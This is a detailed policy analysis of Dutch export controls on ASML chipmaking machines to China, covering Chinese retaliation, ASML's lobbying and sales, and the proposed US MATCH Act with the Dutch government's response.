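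It is unclear how far Beijing meant the restrictions as a reply to the Dutch. The United States had imposed much broader controls and was preparing to tighten them, and its treasury secretary was about to visit Beijing. The restrictions also affected buyers everywhere. If Beijing meant them as a warning to The Hague, they did not work. The Dutch order took effect on 1 September as planned, and the government extended it in 2024 and again in 2025.

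China's threats had more influence on how the Dutch acted. Beijing had often punished other countries with trade restrictions, and CSIS thought fear of retaliation probably explained why the January understanding was kept secret. The same fear helps explain the country-neutral wording of the Dutch controls. It was also one argument for an EU-wide control, which would have left the Netherlands less exposed.

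Beijing had a good reason for restraint as well. Chinese fabs still wanted the ASML machines that required no licence, and they needed parts and engineers for the ones they had. Punishing ASML directly would have hurt China's chip industry. A complete ban on sales and servicing would remove much of Beijing's reason for restraint.

In 2025 China used its control of raw materials far more forcefully. In April it answered Donald Trump's tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals that go into magnets for motors, weapons and precision machines. In October it announced much wider rules, under which some goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This was China's version of the American de minimis rule, which usually sets the threshold at 25 percent. After Trump met Xi at the end of that month, China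 suspended the October rules for a year.

The dispute was with Washington, but European companies needed the licences too. AIVD (2026) concluded that China had used this dependence against both the United States and Europe in 2025, and that the dependence could threaten the Netherlands' ability to make its own strategic choices. The Dutch services had warned of strategic dependencies in a joint threat assessment in November 2022, two months before the understanding with Washington. The AIVD's report on 2022 gives Chinese rare earths as an example of such a dependency.

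### The Nexperia affair

Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that go into almost every car. It is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and has belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech since 2019. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Dutch court papers later showed that in June 2025 American officials had told the Dutch government that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to be exempted from such restrictions. On 29 September the United States extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, which included Nexperia.

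The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to give himself power to block Nexperia's decisions. He feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, and he denied acting under American pressure. In the following week, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the chief executive and gave an outsider control of nearly all the shares.

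On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Nexperia makes many of its chips in Europe but sends about 70 percent of them to China for packaging, so the ban cut off most of its finished products. Within weeks carmakers warned that production lines could stop. Honda halted a plant in Mexico, and the German supplier Bosch cut working hours at some of its European factories. Talks between Trump and Xi on 30 October, in which the Dutch had no part, brought relief. Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year, China began to allow exports for civilian use, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

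The legal fight over the company went on, and in 2026 it grew:

- By the end of August a Chinese court had ordered a freeze on about 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $330 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).
- By early November Nexperia was seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China, reports Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.
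- On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).
- Wingtech's shares had by then lost more than 70 percent of their value that year, Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reported. The officials whom the court put in charge of Nexperia were preparing to ask investors about buying a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

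China imposed its export ban in response to the Dutch intervention in a Chinese-owned company, so the ban cannot count as punishment for the controls on ASML. But it changed what Dutch ministers could expect from a serious dispute with China. China had acted within days, and the ban did the most harm to companies in other countries, whose governments then had reason to press the Dutch government for a quick settlement.

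The effect of Chinese pressure on lithography policy is harder to find. Karremans gave way on Nexperia, at least formally, but the Dutch did not relax their controls on ASML. The EU added the better immersion machines to its own control list on 15 November 2025, four days before Karremans suspended his Nexperia order. Servicing may be different, because stopping it would break contracts with Chinese fabs that depend on it. If the United States forced ASML to stop servicing machines there, Reiners expects Beijing would not hesitate to make an example of the Netherlands, to discourage other countries from siding too closely with Washington.

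### What American goodwill is worth since 2025

If the guarantee worked mainly as a background condition, its influence depends on whether the Dutch still believe in it, and since 2025 they have had reasons to doubt it. In April of that year the two Dutch intelligence services were still sharing data with their American counterparts despite security concerns, according to DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025). By October, six years after Pompeo warned allies that they might lose American intelligence, the services' directors said they were sharing less of their own with the US. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) quoted Akerboom as saying that they now decided case by case and were alert to "the politicisation of intelligence", and the MIVD's Peter Reesink confirmed that "we sometimes don't tell things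 anymore". The services were exchanging more, including raw data, with a group of northern European countries.

The dispute over Greenland was more serious because the United States was seeking the territory of another NATO member. On 17 January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs of 10 percent from February and 25 percent from June unless Denmark agreed to sell the island. He dropped the threat four days later, after meeting Rutte, by then the head of NATO, in Davos. The Netherlands was among the eight countries, even though it had been restricting exports by ASML, its most valuable company, at American request for more than six years.

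That weakens the argument that such concessions earn a small ally better treatment. The concessions may still have helped in less visible ways, or Washington might have treated an uncooperative Netherlands worse. But a minister asking parliament to give up more of ASML's sales for the sake of good relations would now find it harder to say what the country got for the last concession.

The Dutch need for American protection has, if anything, increased. The MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026) estimates that in the most favourable circumstances Russia could be ready for a regional conflict with NATO within a year of the fighting in Ukraine ending. It adds that unpredictable American security policy may affect how Russia weighs costs and benefits. In his foreword, Reesink writes that the Netherlands can no longer take for granted alliances it relied on for years, and that Europe must take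 more responsibility for itself.

These two changes give the Dutch government reasons both to accept and to resist American requests on China. A government that fears Russia and doubts Washington could try to keep the Americans committed by giving them what they ask for. It could also decide that concessions to an unreliable ally achieve little, and focus on European defence and European partners instead. Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act in 2026 suggests that the second view has become more influential, although the government has kept all the controls it adopted when it trusted Washington more.

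## What did ASML want, and what did its lobbying change?

ASML wanted the Dutch government to restrict only its newest machines and to let it keep supplying the Chinese factories that make older kinds of chip. It got most of this in 2023. It did less well in 2024, when licensing spread to older machines, although by then its yearly machine sales to China had roughly quadrupled in two years. Lobbying may explain some of what ASML got, but another explanation is usually at least as good.

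### What the company asked for

ASML publicly accepted that governments may control exports, but argued about how far they should go. After the January 2023 understanding, ASML (2023) reminded investors that its Chinese business was "predominantly directed at mature nodes", meaning older generations of chips. It promised to keep talking to the authorities about how any new rule would affect the global chip supply.

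Peter Wennink, chief executive until April 2024, also thought ASML had already done its share. He said that EUV machines, which it could not sell to China, made up half of its sales. According to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch lithography gear giant ASML expects steady China sales in 2023* (2023), he added that American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research had faced nothing similar until October 2022. He said the American rules had first pushed Chinese chipmakers to invest in capacity for slightly less sophisticated chips. The same month, he told Bloomberg that if China could not buy the machines, it would develop them itself.

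His successor, Christophe Fouquet, has held the same position and been blunter about American motives. In September 2024 he told an investor conference that it was getting harder to argue that the restrictions were about national security. In October 2026 ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that the MATCH Act would speed up China's work on competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026).

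ASML has a clear financial interest in servicing. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion worldwide in 2025, a quarter of total sales, according to its annual report. A servicing ban in China would cost ASML machine sales as well as repair fees, because a chipmaker that cannot count on repairs has much less reason to buy a machine.

### What it spent

ASML reports little spending on lobbying, and its figures are incomplete. In its yearly advocacy report, ASML (2026) lists spending of €1.04 million in 2023, €1.2 million in 2024 and €1.77 million in 2025, nearly all of it in fees to industry associations. The largest fee goes to VNO-NCW, the Dutch employers' federation, and rose from €250,000 to €1.07 million over the same period. VNO-NCW represents Dutch business on all kinds of issues, so the increase is weak evidence that ASML lobbied more on export controls.

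These totals evidently leave out most of what ASML spends on its own lobbyists. For Germany, the company lists a single fee of €40,000 in 2025, but the Bundestag lobby register's *ASML Berlin AG* (2026) reports between €410,001 and €420,000 for the same year, with two full-time staff. In Washington, ProPublica puts ASML's in-house lobbying at about $3.73 million between May 2021 and early 2024, or more than a million dollars a year. ASML also hired outside firms there. Congress.wiki's *ASML US, LLC* lists about $280,000 through Alpine Group Partners, and the site gives the same sum for another firm, OGR.

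The American filings first mention export controls in the last quarter of 2023, when Washington imposed its zero threshold and asked ASML to cancel shipments. Earlier filings list only "trade", which could well have included export controls, and various bills, mostly on chip subsidies. ASML US's *Lobbying Report* (2024), filed that October, lists one lobbyist. By April 2026, ASML US's *Lobbying Report* (2026) listed four, including a former senior staff member of the House of Representatives, and the MATCH Act was first on its list of issues.

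Fanta (2023), in *Meetings with ASML*, a request for European Commission documents, noted that ASML had declared 21 lobby meetings with the Commission since January 2020. There is no figure for what the company spent on lobbying in Brussels. The Commission had no say over the Dutch export control list, so lobbying the Dutch government mattered far more. ASML didn't need an expensive campaign there, because ministers had their own reasons to talk to the country's most valuable company.

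### What it got

The table compares ASML's main wishes with the rules that followed.

| What ASML wanted | What happened | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on the newest immersion machines only | The 2023 order covered the NXT:2000i and later models | The security case was strongest for these machines |
| No controls on machines for older chips | Dry machines stayed free, but the NXT:1970i and 1980i came under American control in 2023 and Dutch control in 2024 | Chinese firms had used such machines to make advanced chips |
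| Continued servicing | Parts and software needed licences, but the Dutch published no ban | Ministers feared Chinese retaliation, and EU law limits controls on repairs |
| The same burden for American and Japanese toolmakers | Washington restricted its own companies in October 2022, and Japan followed in July 2023 | Washington wanted to restrict the whole supply chain anyway |

ASML's influence is most visible in which machines the 2023 order covered. In March of that year, when ministers had spoken only of the "most advanced" immersion machines, ASML said that nobody had given it an exact definition. It took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later models, which it had called "critical immersion" at an investor day four months earlier. The order published in June set the same threshold. Officials may have adopted ASML's category, since no one else knew the machines so well. But the category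 also follows a real gap in accuracy between the NXT:2000i and the previous generation, and officials looking for a technical threshold could have found it without any lobbying.

The government avoided committing itself on servicing. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch might stop renewing licences for spare parts, and Dassen, a Volt MP, asked whether this was true. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2024), Klever, the trade minister, replied that licences would not necessarily stop. She wrote that security was decisive in each case, though the government also considered business interests such as a level playing field. She also said that she had not examined how granting or refusing individual licences would affect the Dutch competitive position, and that this played no part in the decisions. If that is accurate,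 ASML could influence the design of the rules much more than their application.

The same MP asserted that Washington had included American etching equipment in its October 2022 controls only after Dutch companies pressed for a level playing field. That would be a major success for Dutch lobbying, since it would have cost American toolmakers a good deal of business. Klever declined to discuss talks with other governments, and nobody has published evidence for the claim. The United States also had its own reason to control etching equipment, because controls on lithography alone would have left China free to buy everything else an advanced fab needs.

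ASML had a sympathetic minister in the cabinet in September 2024, but the Netherlands still extended export controls to the two older models. NL Times' *Disagreements among PVV ministers over ASML export restrictions* (2024) reported that the economics minister, Dirk Beljaarts, suspected "other interests" behind the extension and suggested that the Americans might be acting out of economic self-interest. Klever stood by her security argument. Even with the extension, ASML could still sell the NXT:1980Di to China more than a year later, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. ASML also benefited from no longer needing American licences for these models, though MPs worried about Dutch sovereignty had wanted that too.

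### The Beethoven package

ASML's strongest leverage was the threat to expand production outside the Netherlands. When it made that threat in early 2024, the cabinet put together a package, code-named Beethoven, to keep the expansion in Veldhoven, according to DutchNews.nl (2025).

The government set out its offer in a letter to the company dated 28 March 2024, *Investeringen in ondernemingsklimaat microchipsector* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, 2024). It offered €2.51 billion up to 2030, with €1.73 billion from the state and €778 million from the region and businesses, and then €80.5 million a year from the state. The money was for technical training, housing and transport around Eindhoven. In return the ministers expressed the "hope and expectation" that ASML would expand in the Netherlands and keep its legal and tax seat there.

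The spending was probably not compensation for lost Chinese sales. The letter mainly answered complaints about staff, housing, roads and electricity, and ASML would have had these complaints without export controls. The spending also benefits other chip companies and the region, and none of it depends on what ASML sells in China. The timing might suggest otherwise, because the letter came three months after ASML cancelled shipments at American request and shortly before Washington asked the Dutch to stop servicing.

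The one documented link is in the fourth of the letter's six points, which concerns export controls. In it, the government promised to do its utmost for an international level playing field whenever it designed such measures. It also promised ASML talks every two weeks with working-level officials, every month with senior officials to prepare strategy, and every three months at political level to decide on it, with extra meetings for urgent cases. The trade minister would press for far-reaching European coordination, which the EU partly achieved when it took over some of the Dutch list in 2025.

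Governments rarely give a company a standing role in planning the rules that will restrict it. But the ministers did not promise to limit the controls, and a little over five months later they extended them to the two older immersion models. Moving abroad would not have freed ASML from controls either. American rules would still have applied, and if it had moved to another EU country, that country's government would have issued the licences.

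### What did consent cost ASML?

ASML reports China's share of both its system sales (machines only) and its total sales (machines, servicing and upgrades), and press accounts often confuse the two. The table gives China's share of system sales, except for 2026, where ASML's forecast is for total sales. The euro amounts are calculated from these shares and ASML's yearly sales.

| Year | China's share of system sales | Sales to China |
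|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | €2.2 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | about 41% | €9.0 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | €8.1 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 20% of total sales | €8.6–9.0 billion, including servicing |

The South China Morning Post calls the 2022 figure a share of total revenue, but €2.16 billion is 14 percent of that year's machine sales. The 2023 figure comes from Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026) and the 2025 figure from TrendForce. For 2024, Caixin Global gives China's share of total sales, 36 percent. China's share of machine sales that year was 49, 49, 47 and 27 percent in ASML's four quarterly results, or about 41 percent for the year when each quarter is weighted by its sales.

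ASML's sales to China almost tripled in 2023, though in January Wennink had expected them to be "about the same" as in 2022. China's share was 8 percent in the first quarter, 24 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third, when the Dutch order took effect. It was 39 percent in the fourth, the last quarter in which ASML could deliver its better immersion machines under existing licences.

Much of this apparent rush to beat the deadline came from orders placed before the Dutch announced anything. In January 2023, Wennink said Chinese customers accounted for about 15 percent of a €40 billion order backlog. That is about €6 billion, nearly as much as China bought in all of 2023. ASML said it could fill these orders faster than planned because customers elsewhere were postponing deliveries. Chinese firms may still have been stockpiling when they ordered, since they had seen the EUV sale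 collapse in 2019 and could read about American pressure from mid-2022.

The surge outlasted the deadline. The Wire China (2024) found that almost half of ASML's sales in the first half of 2024 went to China, its largest market for four quarters running. By then Chinese fabs could no longer get the better immersion machines, so they were buying models that still needed no Dutch licence, including the two that the Dutch would control from September. China's share fell to 27 percent at the end of the year, as one would expect if its fabs had hurried to buy before the rules changed again. But it was back at 42 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*. Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge* reported that Dassen dismissed concerns about stockpiling at that point. He had a reason to, because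 investors would have taken stockpiling as a sign of a coming slump. But China was also building many new fabs for ordinary chips, which explains the later purchases at least as well as stockpiling does.

In January 2024 ASML estimated that the new restrictions would affect 10 to 15 percent of its sales to China. Based on 2023 figures, that is between €0.6 billion and €1 billion, or at most 3.5 percent of the company's total sales. Its machine sales to China then grew by about €2.6 billion in 2024. ASML probably lost more from the EUV machines it might have sold to China since 2019, but its accounts do not show those lost sales. The accounts also cannot show how much of Chinese fabs' buying in 2023 and 2024 was brought forward from later years.

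Sales to China have so far shown little sign of the slump that would follow if most of the surge had been stockpiling. ASML warned in October 2025 that these sales would fall significantly in 2026, and in January it forecast that China would account for about 20 percent of total sales of €34–39 billion, or €6.8–7.8 billion. In July ASML (2026) raised its forecast for total sales to €43–45 billion, and Dassen said that China's share would stay at about 20 percent, according to a transcript published by ASML (2026). That implies sales to China of €8.6–9.0 billion, compared with about €10.2 billion on the same measure in 2024. China's share has fallen by almost half, but mainly because the AI boom has raised sales elsewhere. By October ASML was discussing orders for 2030, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026).

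ASML therefore lost little by accepting the rules, at least up to 2026. They came with months of notice, didn't restrict most of its products and coincided with a boom in the sales they still allowed. Its compliance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a rule that took away most of its Chinese business at once.

### Do controls speed up Chinese rivals?

ASML's main argument against wider controls is that they give China a reason to build its own machines. It is hard to tell how much the controls have contributed to that effort, because the Chinese state was paying for lithography research long before the EUV licence lapsed in 2019. But there is some evidence of how far Chinese companies have come.

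Chinese toolmakers remain well behind in deep ultraviolet lithography. In September 2024 China's industry ministry promoted a domestic dry machine with a resolution of 65 nanometres and an overlay, or alignment error, of 8 nanometres, more than three times that of the least accurate immersion machine on the Dutch list. A year later the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine designed for the 28-nanometre generation and made by Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. A machine in testing can still be years from reliable production.

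China has made more progress on EUV than many outsiders expected. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

In October 2026 Fouquet said that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, Caixin reported. This seems to conflict with Dassen's warning, in the same week, that the MATCH Act would speed them up. The two statements are compatible if Chinese firms lack motivation because their customers can still buy better machines from ASML, and a ban would change that. China's record fits this explanation. It has made a costly effort in EUV, where it cannot buy from ASML at all, and less headway in DUV, where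 it can. But EUV is also what China needs most for advanced chips, so it might have made the same effort anyway. Both statements also serve ASML's interests, because Fouquet's reassures investors and Dassen's gives legislators a reason to oppose the Act.

Supporters of controls reply that China intends to become independent of foreign suppliers whatever the West does, and that selling it machines helps it in the meantime. In October 2025 a US House committee said that ASML and other toolmakers were boosting China's chip industry and supporting its military, and called for tighter controls, according to The Edge Singapore. The Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) put to ASML a finding that the company had made five shipments in 2024 to Chinese customers with ties to the defence industry. Machines already in China can also help its engineers directly. According to Reuters, the Shenzhen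 team used parts from older ASML machines.

Supporters of the ban have the better argument on EUV. Even if the Shenzhen project makes working chips in 2030 and the ban hastened it, China will have gone eleven years without machines it could otherwise have bought from ASML. The case for extending the ban to all immersion machines is weaker. Chinese fabs bought a great many of them between 2023 and 2025, so a ban on new sales would deny them less than the EUV ban did. It would also give Chinese toolmakers many customers who now prefer to buy from ASML.

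## What happens when the request becomes an ultimatum?

Congress may soon settle the argument over immersion machines by law. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the MATCH Act in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. They wanted ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron to face the same curbs as their American competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026). In early December congressional leaders were adding the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Under the act, the United States would ask the Dutch to agree by a set date to much of what they have resisted since 2022, including a ban on all immersion machines.

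### The House text in order

Baumgartner's version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets a timetable that starts on the day the bill becomes law. It would start on 20 December 2026, for example, if the president signed the bill that day.

By 18 February 2027, 60 days later, the Commerce and State Departments would have to send Congress two lists, one of equipment and one of facilities in China and a few other hostile countries. The equipment list would cover tools and components that none of those countries makes both in high volume and to a standard comparable with the market leader's. Officials would have some discretion over what meets that test but would have to include all immersion machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion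 business in China with expanded export curbs*, notes that existing rules only partly restrict ASML's exports of these machines. The Dutch overlay limits of 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, which took two years to negotiate, would no longer matter.

The list of facilities could cost ASML even more. It would include Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, and any plant belonging to SMIC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker, whatever the plant produces. Nobody could send these plants anything that American export law covers. The bill extends that coverage to foreign goods that contain any controlled American content (a zero threshold), or a chip that officials presume was made with American technology. An i-line machine contains chips, so ASML could no longer sell one to an SMIC fab that makes decades-old types of chip, although the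 Dutch have never required a licence for i-line machines. The restrictions would mostly exempt fabs in China that foreign companies already own.

American diplomats would immediately start asking allied governments for matching controls, with a policy of denial for both sales and servicing. After 90 days, officials would brief Congress on the talks and on incentives that might help.

On 19 May 2027, day 150, the two departments would either certify that every allied supplier country had matched the controls or name those that had not. An allied supplier country is any friendly country that makes listed equipment or components. Germany would probably count because of Zeiss's optics, so Dutch compliance alone would not guarantee certification. Most of the penalties apply only to the countries named, but the clause on servicing has no such limit. Read literally, it would make ASML apply for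 an American licence to service listed plants even if the Netherlands had matched the controls and only Japan had not.

The departments could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, to 17 August at the latest. They could do so only if they first certified that at least one allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls as strict as the American ones.

After the deadline, the departments would have to extend American controls to listed equipment from countries that had not adopted matching controls. They could claim authority over the machines themselves, as the foreign direct product rule already allows, or restrict what ASML may do with its American parts. They would also refuse licences for servicing at the listed plants.

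Washington could lift these controls once a country complied. It would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the country had "materially weakened" its own controls or its policy of denial. In September 2024 the Dutch took back the licensing of two older models by adding them to their own list, and they remained free to approve sales. Under the bill, the American controls could return if a Dutch ministry approved too many sales.

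The whole Act would expire after five years.

### The Senate text and the House amendments

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced a companion bill on 13 April, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was among the co-sponsors. ChinaTalk says the two versions differ mainly in tone. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is friendlier and calls a diplomatic agreement, with "positive incentives", the best and most sustainable path, but it doesn't name an incentive or provide money for one.

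But the texts also differ in substance. In the Senate version, the penalties apply country by country, and only if officials certify that they have exhausted diplomacy with that country without success and that more delay would materially undermine American national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with The Hague could prevent the penalties by declining to certify this. The Senate text has no expiry date.

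It is also stricter about when China counts as having caught up. Under the general test, a tool stays off the list only if Chinese makers can meet 75 percent of the demand from hostile countries and chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as happy to use the Chinese version. ASML's dry machines could therefore be listed too, since Chinese ones are well behind.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The committee worked from Baumgartner's rewritten version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which gave allies more time and required somewhat less of them.

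| Provision | House, as introduced | Senate, as introduced | House committee substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of equipment and plants | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Exports that allies must restrict | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing of listed plants | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Licence required |
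| What triggers American controls | An ally has not matched | Officials certify that diplomacy with that ally has failed | An ally has not matched |
| Expiry | 5 years | None | 5 years |

The change on servicing may be smaller than it looks. The substitute would also require officials to certify that they and their allies review servicing applications "under the same standard". The preceding clause sets a presumption of denial for exports. If "the same standard" refers to that presumption, ASML could apply for servicing licences but would seldom get them.

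The substitute is harder on allies in other respects. One possible penalty is the loss of existing licence exemptions, including the one that now lets ASML ship its newer immersion machines from the Netherlands without American permission. The substitute would also have the Commerce Department write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to explain the new controls and the penalties for breaking them.

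Baumgartner drafted another version in June for the House's defence bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Washington would consult allies while drawing up the lists and could keep its certifications to Congress confidential. That would make it easier for an ally to comply quietly, as the Dutch did in January 2023.

### Into the defence bill

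In mid-July, senior senators included the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in a planned amendment to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The technology industry opposed all three bills, and the Trump administration had not taken a public position. *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reported that the House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. The two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

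Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the three measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) says he was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. It also reports that the negotiated version gives allies 150 days, and that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing an outright ban. If so, the negotiators combined the shorter deadline with the milder rule on servicing. As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

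The compromise on servicing helps ASML more than it helps the Dutch government. A licence would let the company keep some of its contracts, but an American official would decide which ones. The Dutch object most to Washington making that decision.

### How the Dutch responded

Quell reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill. That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure chip and AI supply chains. The government evidently saw no contradiction between working with Washington on supply chains and opposing a law that would dictate Dutch export policy. Joining has brought the Dutch no visible relief, since no published version of the bill exempts Pax Silica members. According to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk, Sjoerdsma argued in letters to parliament that countries should be responsible for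 their own export controls, and Dutch diplomats have taken that message to members of Congress.

American pressure also came from outside the bill. In April John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as the autumn. He urged the administration to curb such sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites an August report by the Dutch news site NU.nl that Washington was preparing to press the Netherlands for a near-total ban on ASML's sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

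Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also alleged that an EUV machine might have reached China, which ASML denied. If he was right, the machine got past an existing ban, and the MATCH Act's stricter rules for older models would not have stopped it. The accusation suggests that the administration had little faith in ASML's account of its own machines.

The Dutch government's language became sharper in November. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales was unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes this as a formal rejection on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told MPs that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. That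 overstates the effect of the House bill as introduced, because ASML could still supply most foreign-owned fabs there and sell unlisted machines to Chinese companies that are not on the list of facilities. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) reported that parliament still rallied behind the company.

Sjoerdsma also said that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass and was working closely with Brussels, because the law would affect the whole EU. The Dutch have looked for support in Berlin and Paris too. In 2023 they tried and failed to interest Germany in a joint response. This time German companies are more directly exposed, because the House committee's text names optics and lasers among the components that officials should consider controlling.

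The EU normally needs roughly 190 days to reach a finding under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, so a 240-day deadline would have left enough time for one, but a 150-day deadline would not.

### Is the bill fair, and would it work?

The bill's supporters complain that American toolmakers cannot sell to or service China's advanced fabs while their Dutch and Japanese competitors can. The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT* calls this a gap in American export controls that China exploits, and FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank, says the bill would close it. The gap is real for servicing, but it is narrower for sales than the coalition implies, because since September 2024 the Dutch have required licences for the same immersion machines as the Americans do. ChinaTalk says allied companies get up to a quarter of their income from servicing tools in China, but ASML gets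 that share from servicing and upgrades worldwide, not just in China.

The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. ASML's machine sales there came to about €8 billion that year. The Dutch can fairly reply that Washington's choice to restrict its own companies gives it no right to restrict Dutch ones.

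The sponsors' larger argument is that the bill would hold back China's chipmaking. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without these tools China could not make its own chips and probably would not be able to for years, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). It is doubtful that blocking sales of new machines alone would have this effect, because Chinese fabs have already bought so many. It is more plausible that blocking servicing would. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the tools in China's advanced fabs would stop working within a year without servicing. ChinaTalk doubts this, partly because unauthorised suppliers could copy many parts, but it agrees that China has the fewest alternatives in lithography. If officials grant many servicing licences under the December compromise, the bill will lose much of the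 effect its supporters hope for.

An act of Congress would also make American threats more believable. The Biden administration began to back away from its July 2024 threat within two weeks, whereas the House text would require the departments to act. ChinaTalk adds that American negotiators could tell Beijing that Congress had left them no choice. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said of another law that he finds it very useful to be able to refer things to "the Hill".

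But the officials who enforce the law would still work for a president who likes to make deals. ChinaTalk notes that the Trump administration has not substantively updated the chip controls since December 2024 and has considered loosening them. It expects the administration to find some leeway. If the House's five-year expiry survives, the controls would also be less permanent than ChinaTalk and Tom's Hardware suggest.

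The Dutch have a good argument based on the administration's own record. Washington still considers, case by case, Nvidia's applications to sell finished H200 AI processors to China, so it can't easily tell The Hague that an older immersion machine is too dangerous to export. Supporters can answer that the same package would bar sales of Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. That would reduce the inconsistency, though some sales of advanced chips could continue.

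ChinaTalk plays down the damage to the alliance, arguing that European governments did not break with Washington over Greenland and that a few lines of export regulation are minor by comparison. This assumes that allies judge each grievance separately. The Dutch intelligence services were already sharing less with the Americans before the Greenland dispute, and a government that has absorbed several such episodes may be less willing to overlook the next one. The damage might also appear elsewhere, for example the next time Washington needs Dutch help that it cannot compel by law.

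China could add to those costs. In July, Beijing condemned the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Dutch ministers learned from the Nexperia affair how quickly China can act on such a complaint.

### Compared with January 2023

ASML expected the first restrictions to affect at most 15 percent of its sales to China. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion at risk, most of what the company expects to sell there in 2026. ASML can afford the loss better than it could have three years ago. Its net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was €5 billion, compared with €2.1 billion a year earlier, and it has long queues of customers elsewhere. The bill would therefore hurt ASML's Chinese business more than the company as a whole, and the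 Dutch government's case against it depends more on sovereignty than on the company's survival.

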